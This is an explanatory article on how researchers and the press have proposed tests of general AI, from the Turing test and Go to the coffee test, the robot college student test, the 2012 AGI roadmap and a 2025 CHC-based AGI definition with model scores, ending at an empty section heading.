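# Proposed tests of general AI beyond games, and how lists of them shape expectations

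## Why a victory at Go led people to propose new tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, though definitions differ in detail. Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has described AGI as a machine that can flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. Nobody can tell how general a program's abilities are by inspecting its code, so researchers, journalists and forecasters have proposed tests.

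Some of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. One example is the Arcade Learning Environment, which scores a program on more than a hundred old Atari video games. A milestone is a single achievement that a machine either has or has not reached, such as beating the world chess champion. An informal list is a set of proposed tests with no fixed tasks, scoring rule or organiser, like the list of 22 games that the news site Quartz published during AlphaGo's match with the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. By 2026 leading language models had passed 90 per cent accuracy on several popular question sets, and researchers were writing harder ones.

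### The Turing test

Most later lists were meant to replace a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. A human judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. Typing hides voice and appearance, and the judge may raise any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The test is an operational definition, meaning that it defines thinking by what an observer would see, in this case a judge who cannot reliably tell the machine from the person. Critics object that a program can do well by dodging questions and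 imitating human quirks, which is one reason researchers proposed replacement contests in 2015.

### Games as yardsticks

Turing also wrote an early chess program. No computer could yet run it, so he did the calculations with pen and paper, as Togelius recounts in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). Board games kept their place in AI research for practical reasons. Murray Campbell, who worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, gave some of the reasons in the Los Angeles Times article *With AI having beaten humans in board games, what’s next?* (2016). He said that it is clear who won and who lost, and that there is always a human to measure against. The rules are complete, and neither player can hide anything. In her essay *Game Playing* (1999), Epstein pointed out that a hard game still forces a program to deal with search, learning, planning and knowledge representation.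 She also thought that the games people like are probably the ones they are good at, so a program that played many of them well would have to simulate important cognitive skills.

Researchers can also run experiments much faster with games than with robots. Togelius began his doctorate planning to work on robots that learn from their mistakes. Such a robot has to attempt each task thousands of times, and each attempt might take a few minutes, so a simple experiment took days even if nothing broke. A computer can simulate millions of moves a second in a classic board game. In *Changing the Game* (2016), Riczu reports that Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, compares games to the biologist's fruit flies, as a simplified system for testing theories.

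### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

The program Chinook became world champion at checkers in 1994. Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, beat an early version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved one, 3½–2½, in May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on custom-built hardware and evaluated them using rules that human experts had written and tuned.

Within weeks of Deep Blue's victory, Go replaced chess as the test. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, published in the New York Times in July 1997, explained why Deep Blue's approach would fail at Go. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a Go player among about 200. Four moves therefore produce about 1.5 million possible lines of play in chess (35⁴) and 1.6 billion in Go (200⁴). Even after discarding most of the branches, a program looking 14 moves ahead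 in Go would have about 10¹⁶ possibilities to consider, and a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move.

The search would not have helped much, because the program must then judge which of the resulting positions is best. In chess it can start by adding up the value of the pieces, but all the stones in Go are alike, and experts judge whether a group will survive by patterns they have learned to recognize. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game. The article concluded that when one did, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

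It took 19 years. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of examining them all. It also used neural networks trained on professional games and on games against itself to judge which moves to consider and which side is ahead. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that the program had beaten the European champion. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna told Conn for *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) that many experts had not expected this within the next decade. In March AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, in Seoul and won four games to one.

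### Why the win showed less than expected

Few commentators concluded from AlphaGo's win that machines were close to human intelligence, though by the standard the New York Times had set in 1997, they should have been. *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a post on Scientific American's blog network, called the win "a relatively narrow achievement". *What AlphaGo's win could mean*, in the Christian Science Monitor, said that general AI still seemed a long way off, and Google agreed in its statement after the match.

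The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Go is an unusually clear case because the earlier claim is in print. People had already treated chess similarly. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1997 magazine article that dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game as calculation and "not artificial intelligence", then described its win in the second as brilliant and creative.

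Besides shifting the goalposts, people were correcting a mistaken assumption. Those who picked Go had assumed that a program would need something like intuition to play it well, and that a program with intuition would be good at many other things. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis argued that AlphaGo bore out the first assumption, since its neural networks supplied an element of what one might call intuition. The second assumption was wrong, because AlphaGo could play only Go, just as Deep Blue could play only chess. Epstein had explained in 1999 that powerful programs typically play a single game because they depend on stored openings, endings and scoring rules that are useless anywhere else. AlphaGo's successors learned without human examples, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose critique Canaan and colleagues discuss, noted that they could not cope with a variation on the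 rules without further training.

DeepMind's methods did carry over to other games. In 2017 its researchers trained a similar design separately on Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and the resulting programs beat the leading ones at all three. So a win at Go was decent evidence that the technique was powerful, but poor evidence that the winning program could do other things.

Togelius, although he advocates using games in research, had two further objections to the old tests. Classic board games require a very narrow range of thinking, since players take turns moving a few pieces on a grid under fixed rules. Entrants also tune their programs to whichever game the organisers choose. In a car-racing competition he describes, the early winners used neural networks that had evolved to keep a car on the track. Later entrants did better by writing simple steering rules by hand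 and using learning only for the shape of the circuit, which was clever engineering but showed little about intelligence. His remedy was a competition in which each program plays ten video games that only the organisers have seen. He based the idea on the work of the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as roughly an agent's average performance over all possible problems. No one can test a program on all possible problems, but a sample of unfamiliar ones is a rough substitute.

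Canaan and colleagues doubt that any game can settle whether a machine has human-level intelligence, because the two players never compete on equal terms. When OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, it received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as data, while a human has to click on the units one by one. The players' experience differs too, since AlphaGo needed hundreds of millions of practice games and Lee had played perhaps fifty thousand, according to Nintil's 2016 blog post *Future challenges for AI*. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a truly fair opponent would have to be human, or very nearly so, in body, mind and social setting. This is a strong objection to treating a game as proof of human-level intelligence, but a much weaker one to using games to compare programs.

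### The lists of March 2016

The search for a successor to Go began before the match was over. New Scientist asked experts what the next challenge should be, and other outlets published their own answers. On the morning after the first game, Hassabis named no-limit poker and StarCraft, a strategy video game, in an interview with Byford published as *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Both are games of imperfect information, in which players cannot see everything relevant to their decisions. Canaan and colleagues cite an estimate that StarCraft has 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states, compared with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

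Tuomas Sandholm, who studies AI at Carnegie Mellon University, also chose poker. He told the Los Angeles Times that his group had the world's best program for two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, and that about a dozen people could still beat it. The Inverse article *Poker or Magic* added Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players draw cards at random and can bluff because their hands are hidden. Contributors to a forum thread, *After Go, what games should be next for DeepMind?*, suggested collectible card games and fantasy football.

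The Quartz list, *A short list of games robots still can't win*, was a joke to keep Lee's spirits up. It runs from tag and Jenga to Russian roulette and global thermonuclear war, with three entries for Monopoly. Its introduction also mentions two tasks outside games that robots did badly at the time, walking down stairs and assembling Ikea furniture.

Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that researchers build a program that could learn any game and beat the champions at it. He also suggested giving machines school examinations, such as the SAT, the American college entrance test, or an eighth-grade science paper, which his institute was already doing. He said computers can easily store and repeat facts but have difficulty with a question about a ball rolling down a hill, because they have to work out what situation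 the words describe. Thomas Johnson, the founder of a robotic toy company, wanted to test machines in open environments where nobody supplies all the rules in advance. Jean-Christophe Baillie, another technology entrepreneur, went further and argued that there is "no AI without robotics", according to Synced's summary in *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017).

Of the seven March 2016 proposals described above, five consist entirely of games, Etzioni's is half games, and only Johnson's has none. This count treats the forum thread as one proposal and excludes New Scientist's. Games are so common partly because of how the questions were worded. Byford had asked Hassabis about another contest between AI and a game, and the forum thread's title was a request for games. When the same interview turned to robots, Hassabis described a problem outside games. He said no one can program a robot in advance to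 tidy a house, because every house has its own layout, the mess changes from day to day, and the owner may want the clothes folded a particular way.

Games remained the preferred tests after that month. Canaan and colleagues report that interest in video games as benchmarks rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory, because researchers wanted something harder than Go. In November Lubin published *Here's How Close AI is to Beating Humans in Different Games* (2016), another survey made up of games. The Nintil post is an exception. It ranks its challenges by difficulty, from card games and StarCraft to automated engineering and, finally, spotting a profitable business opportunity in the real world.

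Programs soon passed several of the serious proposed tests. They beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019. In January 2019 DeepMind unveiled a StarCraft II program that had already beaten two professionals in private matches. It then lost a public game to one of them, after its developers made it move its view around the map as a human must. Machines also matched people on some school science examinations in 2019, and in 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 scored at the 89th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section.

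### Which lists a game prompted

Go became the next test because Deep Blue had won at chess, and AlphaGo's win prompted the press lists of 2016. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, also requested tasks after AlphaGo's win. The link to a game victory is more doubtful for robot football. The founders of RoboCup, the robot football tournament, announced their plans in 1995, two years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, although *Why football, not chess, is the true final frontier for robotic artificial intelligence*, published by Robohub, presents robot football as the challenge that scientists took up after his defeat. The Turing test is older than any program that could beat a champion, and the contests of 2015 were a response to the test's faults. The proposals that a machine should make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earn a university degree also predate AlphaGo's match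 against Lee.

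## The coffee test and the robot college student

In the late 2000s, when most of their colleagues worked on narrower problems, a small group of researchers trying to build AGI proposed testing machines by having them make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earn a university degree. Both tests changed as others repeated them. The later versions are easier in some respects, and writers have made stronger claims about them.

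### How a prediction became a test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak supplied the idea for the coffee test, though he was making a prediction rather than proposing a test. In "Three Minutes with Steve Wozniak", an interview that PC World published on 19 July 2007, he doubted that anyone would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, turned the remark into a test at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularise the term AGI, organised the workshop with the engineer Itamar Arel. Hall writes in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* that the participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded program could not. They considered the Turing test too hard and misdirected, because a machine has to fool a judge to pass it.

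In the test Hall proposed, which he called the Wozniak Test, the robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must knock or ring, explain why it has come, and wait for an invitation to enter. It then has to find the kitchen, supplies and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

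Hall described the task as a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses", is the nickname of an early theorem in Euclid that beginners have to get past, so he seems to have meant a hurdle on the way to AGI. In the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he reduced the test to making coffee in any randomly chosen home and treated it as a special case of the employment test, AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's proposal that machines should be able to do people's jobs. The workshop's participants copied most of Hall's rules word for word in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011), but they made a larger claim for the task, calling it a "Turing Test" equivalent for AGI with a body. The article appeared in AI Magazine in spring 2012.

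Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, said that the coffee test would be extremely difficult to game, but Goertzel was less confident elsewhere. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) listed the coffee test among possible measures of partial progress. They put the Turing test and the "Robot College Student test" in a different category, as candidates for showing that someone had built human-level AGI. They also reported that researchers disagreed about tasks like coffee-making. Some thought only a machine well on the way to AGI could do them, and others thought a team could "game" them with a system designed for the purpose.

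Goertzel and Wigmore had a theory about why partial progress is so hard to test. Suppose human-level intelligence needs ten components working together. A machine with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might be able to do hardly anything. Suppose also that for any single task, somebody can write a simple special-purpose program that outperforms the six-component machine. Then a special-purpose program will beat the machine on every test of partial progress. They admitted that they had not proved the theory. It was also convenient for people who were building a general system and had little to show for it, since it implies that a lack of impressive results need not mean they are on the wrong path. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this suspicion and said they would love to have a rigorous test.

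Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, suggested a remedy in the comments under the post. He would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if the same system could show how it had learned the skills that lead up to making coffee. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the robot reveal it in stages.

### Muehlhauser's list and its copies

The degree test developed over several years. Goertzel's *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008) proposed "Online School Tests", in which a system would try to succeed in existing online courses. By June 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore were describing a robot that passes university while its teachers judge it exactly as they would a human student. In the version people usually cite, from 2012, Goertzel said he would accept that AGI existed when a robot could enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans"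 and get its degree.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, brought the tests together in 2013. MIRI's *What is AGI?* gives four operational definitions in what he considered increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test. For the coffee test he quoted a sentence that also appears in Goertzel and Wigmore's post, crediting it to Goertzel and colleagues (2012) and mentioning Wozniak in a footnote. Goertzel and Wigmore had used the sentence as an example of how to test partial progress, but Muehlhauser wrote that if a robot could do this, "perhaps we should consider it to have general intelligence". Goertzel had given him feedback on the post, so he presumably did not object strongly.

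Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test but warned against trusting any of the four too much. He noted that leading researchers had once expected a successful chess program to reveal the core of human thought. He also said that in the 1960s he might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Google built one using what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

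The list then spread without the warning. By January 2016, a circulating copy credited Goertzel with the coffee test. *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research*, a 2019 blog post, reproduces a later version that credits Wozniak. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* also credited Wozniak as it stood on 7 July 2022. Neither credit is quite right, since Wozniak made the prediction and Hall turned it into a test. Hall's name is missing from both versions.

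The wording changed too:

- Wozniak's "unfamiliar house", which Hall had made a randomly chosen one, became "an average American home". A team could satisfy that wording with a house in which its robot had practised.
- Goertzel and Wigmore's robot had to work out "what the buttons do". In Wikipedia's version it brews the coffee "by pushing the proper buttons", which leaves less emphasis on discovering how the machine works.
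- The conversation at the door and the householder's taste in coffee disappeared.
- Goertzel's robot student had to take classes in the same way as humans. Wikipedia's machine takes and passes "the same classes that humans would", so the comparison is now between the courses and no longer between the ways of attending them.

Wozniak's own position also became more like a test. In an interview for Assembly's *What does the Woz want*, he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. Investors still repeat the original story. In *The robot coffee test*, Gunz (2026) says Wozniak predicted that robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee, and illustrates the difficulty with an unfamiliar machine rather than an unfamiliar house.

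### What making the coffee requires

Coffee-making divides into six steps, and each one depends on different skills.

| Step | What the robot has to do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Explain itself at the door, and notice if it has the wrong house or is unwelcome | Conversation, social judgement |
| Search | Find the kitchen, the coffee and a cup without hitting furniture or pets | Vision, navigation, knowledge of where people keep things |
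| Recognise the machine | Identify a coffee maker of a model it has never met | Generalising from other examples |
| Infer the controls | Work out what the buttons, lids and levers do | Reasoning by analogy, learning by trial |
| Handle objects | Pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup | Dexterity guided by sight and touch |
| Recover from mistakes | Notice a spill, a failed grasp or a missing part, and try something else | Monitoring, replanning, physical reasoning |

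As an example of the physical reasoning involved, Adams and colleagues note that a drip pot will work without its top and a percolator will not, so a robot that cannot find the lid needs to understand how the two devices make coffee. They thought the hardest part was coordinating all the skills, because the robot has to break the job into separate problems itself as well as solve them.

Hall estimated that a ten-year-old who had spent a week making coffee in different homes could then do it in the vast majority of others. He conceded that programmers could hand-code most of the necessary skills. But building a coffee maker into the robot would be cheaper for anyone who only wanted coffee, so he concluded that the only economical approach was a robot that could learn any similar household chore.

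This argument overlooks that a robot could be trained heavily on one chore. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day remotely controlling a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee, so that humanoids can learn from the recordings. A company that pays for enough of this work might get a robot that makes coffee well but can do little else. Testing in a randomly chosen home is the best protection against that, but the later wordings weakened this condition.

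### Robots that have made coffee

Claims to have built household robots are much older than the coffee test. In the Foresight Institute's *AI*, written some years before 2020, Hall mentions a 1930 advertisement for a robot maid. He doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the test, including Mahru-Z, a Korean robot maid with a budget of about $3 million a year. He expected robots to become usable within a decade and skilful in the decade after that.

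In January 2024 the California company Figure showed its humanoid robot Figure 01 making coffee with a Keurig, a machine that brews from sealed pods. The robot had learned the task from video demonstrations, and its neural networks converted camera images directly into movements. The demonstration tested object handling, but the task was easy because a pod needs no measuring and the machine does the pouring. It did not test whether the robot could recognise an unfamiliar machine or work out its controls, because the robot had already learned to use this one.

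Researchers at the University of Edinburgh came closer to the test in some respects with ELLMER, a system for controlling a robotic arm, which they described in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. The arm interprets a verbal request, analyses its surroundings and makes the coffee. Unlike a robot replaying a fixed sequence, it can adjust to some unexpected problems. But it cannot go to a house and look for the kitchen, as the test requires.

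Making espresso requires more dexterity than using a pod machine. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes Memo, a wheeled robot made by Sunday Robotics, making espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Memo fills the metal filter holder with ground coffee, presses the coffee down with controlled force, locks the holder into the machine, places a cup, starts the brewing and delivers the drink. It learned from people who wore sensor gloves while doing real chores. The sequence is good evidence of skilled handling, and delivering the drink meets Hall's requirement to serve the coffee. But the sequence begins at the counter, so Memo did not have to search the house.

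### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The best demonstrations of 2026 addressed the other part of Wozniak's remark, the unfamiliar house. In January, Figure had shown that a robot could get through a long task. According to Chip.pl's *Figure Helix 02, humanoidalny robot sterowany przez zintegrowaną sieć neuronową* (2026), a humanoid running the company's Helix 02 software loaded and unloaded a dishwasher in a real kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help or a restart.

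In September, Figure moved on to homes the robot had not seen. Adcock (2026), the head of Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure had excluded the homes from the training of its new software, Helix 2.5, and did not adjust the system to their layouts or furniture. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and put them away, and made beds. Figure said the robot could recover from mistakes without direct human intervention.

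In a controlled comparison, Figure reported that the robot completed the whole task 56 per cent of the time when its software had first trained on recordings of human behaviour, compared with 9 per cent for a similar model without that training. The difference suggests that the robot learned something from the recordings that it could use in new places, though the figures come from the company and have had no independent peer review. Even with the training, the robot failed almost half the time, which leaves it well short of Hall's ten-year-old. None of the three chores required it to work out the controls of an appliance.

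Apple reported a higher success rate. According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), the company trained its HALO system in 1,000 virtual homes, and a robot using the system succeeded 91 per cent of the time in real homes that were new to it. This does not show that Apple's robot is better than Figure's, because the companies did not test their robots on the same tasks in the same houses.

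HomeBody, a system from Stanford University and Caltech, came closest to the searching that the coffee test requires. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the researchers put a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall in a kitchen it had never seen and told it to explore. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra chose where the robot should look, and the system built a digital copy of the room as its memory. The robot then gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons of milk and juice. In another task, a person asked for forgotten medication without saying where it was. The robot searched its stored images, identified the right drawer, opened it and handed over the tablets.

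When HomeBody fails to grasp something, it tries another grip or moves to a new position, and if that does not work, the language model makes a new plan. So it met the search and recovery steps, at least in the one laboratory kitchen where the team had demonstrated two tasks. It did not brew the coffee it collected. The language model chooses among five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening drawers, and an unfamiliar coffee machine would probably require others. The robot is also slow. It stands still while waiting for the model's output, and the researchers sped up parts of their video by up to 14 times.

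Figure's and HomeBody's robots could work in unfamiliar places, but they did not make coffee there. Figure 01, the Edinburgh arm and Memo made coffee, but they began beside the equipment. To pass the test, a robot would have to work in an unfamiliar place and make coffee there in one visit, with a machine it had never used before. Robots still make news by doing easier household jobs. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, published in December, DeGeurin (2026) calls folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks robots have taken on.

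### Examinations and the rest of a degree

Passing examinations is only one part of earning a degree, and it is the part that best suits a language model. A student also has to do the following:

- Enrol, which means meeting the entry requirements, choosing courses and keeping to deadlines. This takes planning and the ability to deal with an institution.
- Attend classes, follow a discussion as it happens and join in. A student needs perception, conversation and some sense of what other people know.
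- Learn from the teaching, and remember one year's material well enough to build on it in the next.
- Write essays, carry out laboratory work and contribute to group projects, which require sustained effort, manual skill and cooperation.

Examiners do not normally check all of these abilities separately. They can assume that a person who writes a good paper on thermodynamics has learned the subject and could probably discuss it in a seminar. Goertzel explained in the discussion of his 2011 post why this assumption fails for machines. In people, skill at verbal analogy problems goes together with many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved such problems reasonably well at the time had no others.

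GPT-4's high score on the SAT's mathematics section is mostly evidence about whether it could gain admission. A language model may also have learned a course's content during training, so it could pass the final examination without learning anything from the teacher. A list of passed examinations therefore does not establish that a model can learn from teachers, which Goertzel's wording requires.

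Muehlhauser thought the robot college student test was probably harder than the coffee test. He had the order wrong if only exams count, since machines now do well on many written tests but making coffee in an unfamiliar house remains difficult for them. He may still be right if the student must be a robot that attends classes as people do, because it would need many of the physical skills the coffee test requires and would have to use them for years.

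Much also depends on whether an online degree counts. Many people earn one without entering a classroom. A program that did the same would satisfy Wikipedia's wording and Goertzel's 2008 proposal. It would satisfy his 2012 wording only if online study counts as taking classes in the same way as humans and a program without a body counts as a robot.

Before a machine could earn a degree, a university would also have to agree to admit it, or somebody would have to enrol it under a false identity, which would bring back the deception that Hall's colleagues disliked in the Turing test. This obstacle has nothing to do with intelligence, so the fact that a machine has no degree is weak evidence about what it can do.

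## Tests derived from lists of human abilities

Making coffee uses only some human abilities. Another way to build a test is to list human mental abilities and then find tasks that exercise each one. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2012 article that included Hall's coffee test, was an early attempt at this. Two teams have returned to the idea since language models began to do well in exams. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a definition of AGI in October 2025, and a team at Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026.

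### The 2012 roadmap

Researchers had been discussing how to measure progress towards human-level AI for about a year before the Tennessee workshop of October 2009. John Laird and Pat Langley organised two meetings on the subject, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009. Arel then presented the idea of a roadmap at a workshop after that year's AGI conference. Adams and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. Nearly every project that gave its system a real or simulated body had done so in a way that other groups could not repeat.

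At first the participants had not agreed on where their roadmap should start or end. They settled on human development from birth to adulthood. One axis of their map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, from the infant who learns to reach and grasp to the adolescent who reasons about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books and calculators.

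Adams and colleagues also drew up a table of 14 areas of competency: perception, memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, communication, physical action, social interaction, motivation, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creating, and handling quantities. Each area is subdivided, so that learning, for example, includes learning by imitation, from rewards, through dialogue, from books and other media, and by experiment. They called the table an intuitive aid to inventing tasks, because cognitive science could not yet supply a complete list.

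Each scenario combines a set of tasks with the environment where the system performs them. Adams and colleagues count seven scenarios but describe only six under separate headings, perhaps because the preschool scenario has two versions, one for a robot and one for an agent in a virtual world. The other five are learning video games, working through school reading books, retelling stories and films, attending high school, and making coffee.

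### Video games and preschool

In the video game scenario, the system receives the same picture and sound as a player and sends back the same control signals, without access to the game's code. Its developers don't know some of the games before the competition, so the system has to find out by experiment what the objects are and what the controls do. This tests vision and learning. The system also needs strategic planning, since a move may earn points only much later, and it has to work out which of its earlier actions earned them. The games can start with ones as simple as Pong and progress to three-dimensional ones such as Half-Life. Testers would record the system's score in each game and the time it took to learn it. They would not require it to match people at any single game, since the aim is to succeed at many. Togelius's competition with ten unseen games, described earlier, is very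 similar.

The preschool scenario covers more of the table. The classroom has separate areas for blocks, conversation, handling objects, ball games and acting. Three of the example tasks show how Adams and colleagues meant to turn an ability into something a tester could observe:

- **Learning through dialogue.** A teacher helps the agent build a structure such as a pyramid of blocks. The agent should learn faster when it receives spoken instructions as well as demonstrations and rewards than when it receives only demonstrations and rewards.
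- **Theory of mind**, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. Sam sees Ben put a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.
- **Episodic memory**, or memory for particular events. The robot should answer questions about occasions when it received an unusually large or small reward much more accurately than questions about random moments.

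Testers score two of these tasks by comparing the system's performance under different conditions, so they don't need a human pass mark. They could also adapt the many tests psychologists already use with young children and compare the system's results with the children's.

Unlike Goertzel's robot student, the agent in the high school scenario can skip perception. A screen in a real classroom shows the agent as an avatar among avatars of the students and teacher. If the software cannot recognise speech or gestures, hidden staff do it without the students' knowledge. Testers would assess the agent's academic progress and how it solves problems. They would also survey its classmates about its social behaviour and check whether its presence affected how much they learned.

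Adams and colleagues offered a rough scale of overall progress. A system that performed well in 25 per cent of the competency areas, across several scenarios, would represent "interesting AGI progress". At 50 per cent its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent they could say they were almost there. The scale counts all areas equally, so a system that did well in 13 of the 14 would reach 93 per cent even if the missing one was memory.

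### Why one decisive test would not do

Adams and colleagues wanted many scenarios partly because researchers disagreed about what to build first. Those working on developmental robotics or deep learning usually began with perception and movement, while those who favoured logic began with language and inference. A single contest would have to put some tasks before others, so it would appeal mainly to researchers whose methods suited that order.

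A single environment also tends to favour tasks that fit it. Adams and colleagues thought RoboCup football too narrow for this reason, though they admired that some of its leagues gave every team the same robot. They also mentioned IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in early 2011 but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that a frequent flier could have answered.

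Their third reason was that several groups working on the same scenarios with different methods could compare results and learn from each other, even if nobody held a contest.

A team could pass a test made of many tasks by writing a separate program for each task and adding a simple switch that picks the right one. Adams and colleagues called this weakness the "big switch statement". To counter it, they proposed drawing the tasks from broad families and the environment from a broad class, so that developers would know that the test involved a preschool or a textbook but not which one. Many of the tasks also require learning, so even the separate programs would have to learn. These precautions make cheating harder but do not rule it out. Adams and colleagues did not write the full set of tasks or choose measurements for them, and they invited other researchers to help.

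### A definition based on intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a finished test. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in measuring mental abilities (psychometrics).

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, the psychologists infer that the tests draw on a common ability. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, the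 theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the broad abilities, left out physical and sensory ones such as smell, touch and bodily movement, and defined ten domains. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
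|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, theory of mind | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
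| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It also earned both points available for theory of mind, where GPT-4 had earned none. One example question, about a shopper who picks up a can that contains mouldy crisps, requires the same skill as the preschool problem about Sam and the ball. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

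Hendrycks and colleagues do not provide a fixed set of questions. They describe the tasks, give examples, and leave testers to use the best materials available. A company therefore cannot reach 100 by training its model on one published dataset, and testers can rephrase questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. But graders must use their own judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals. The definition also leaves open whether a system must ever act without a prompt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out this ambiguity, but praises the definition for identifying precisely which people it compares machines with.

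Scores for newer models are hard to find. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Since then OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the latest version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that Hendrycks and colleagues associate with on-the-spot reasoning. Astra would probably gain points for that kind of reasoning, but it is less clear that it would gain any for storing memories. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra learns during a session but that the learning "dies with the run". This is a consultancy's judgement of one performance, not a score.

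Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the scores suggested AI was already halfway to AGI. This reading assumes that every point is about equally hard to earn. None of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from long-term memory storage.

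### How an average can hide a zero

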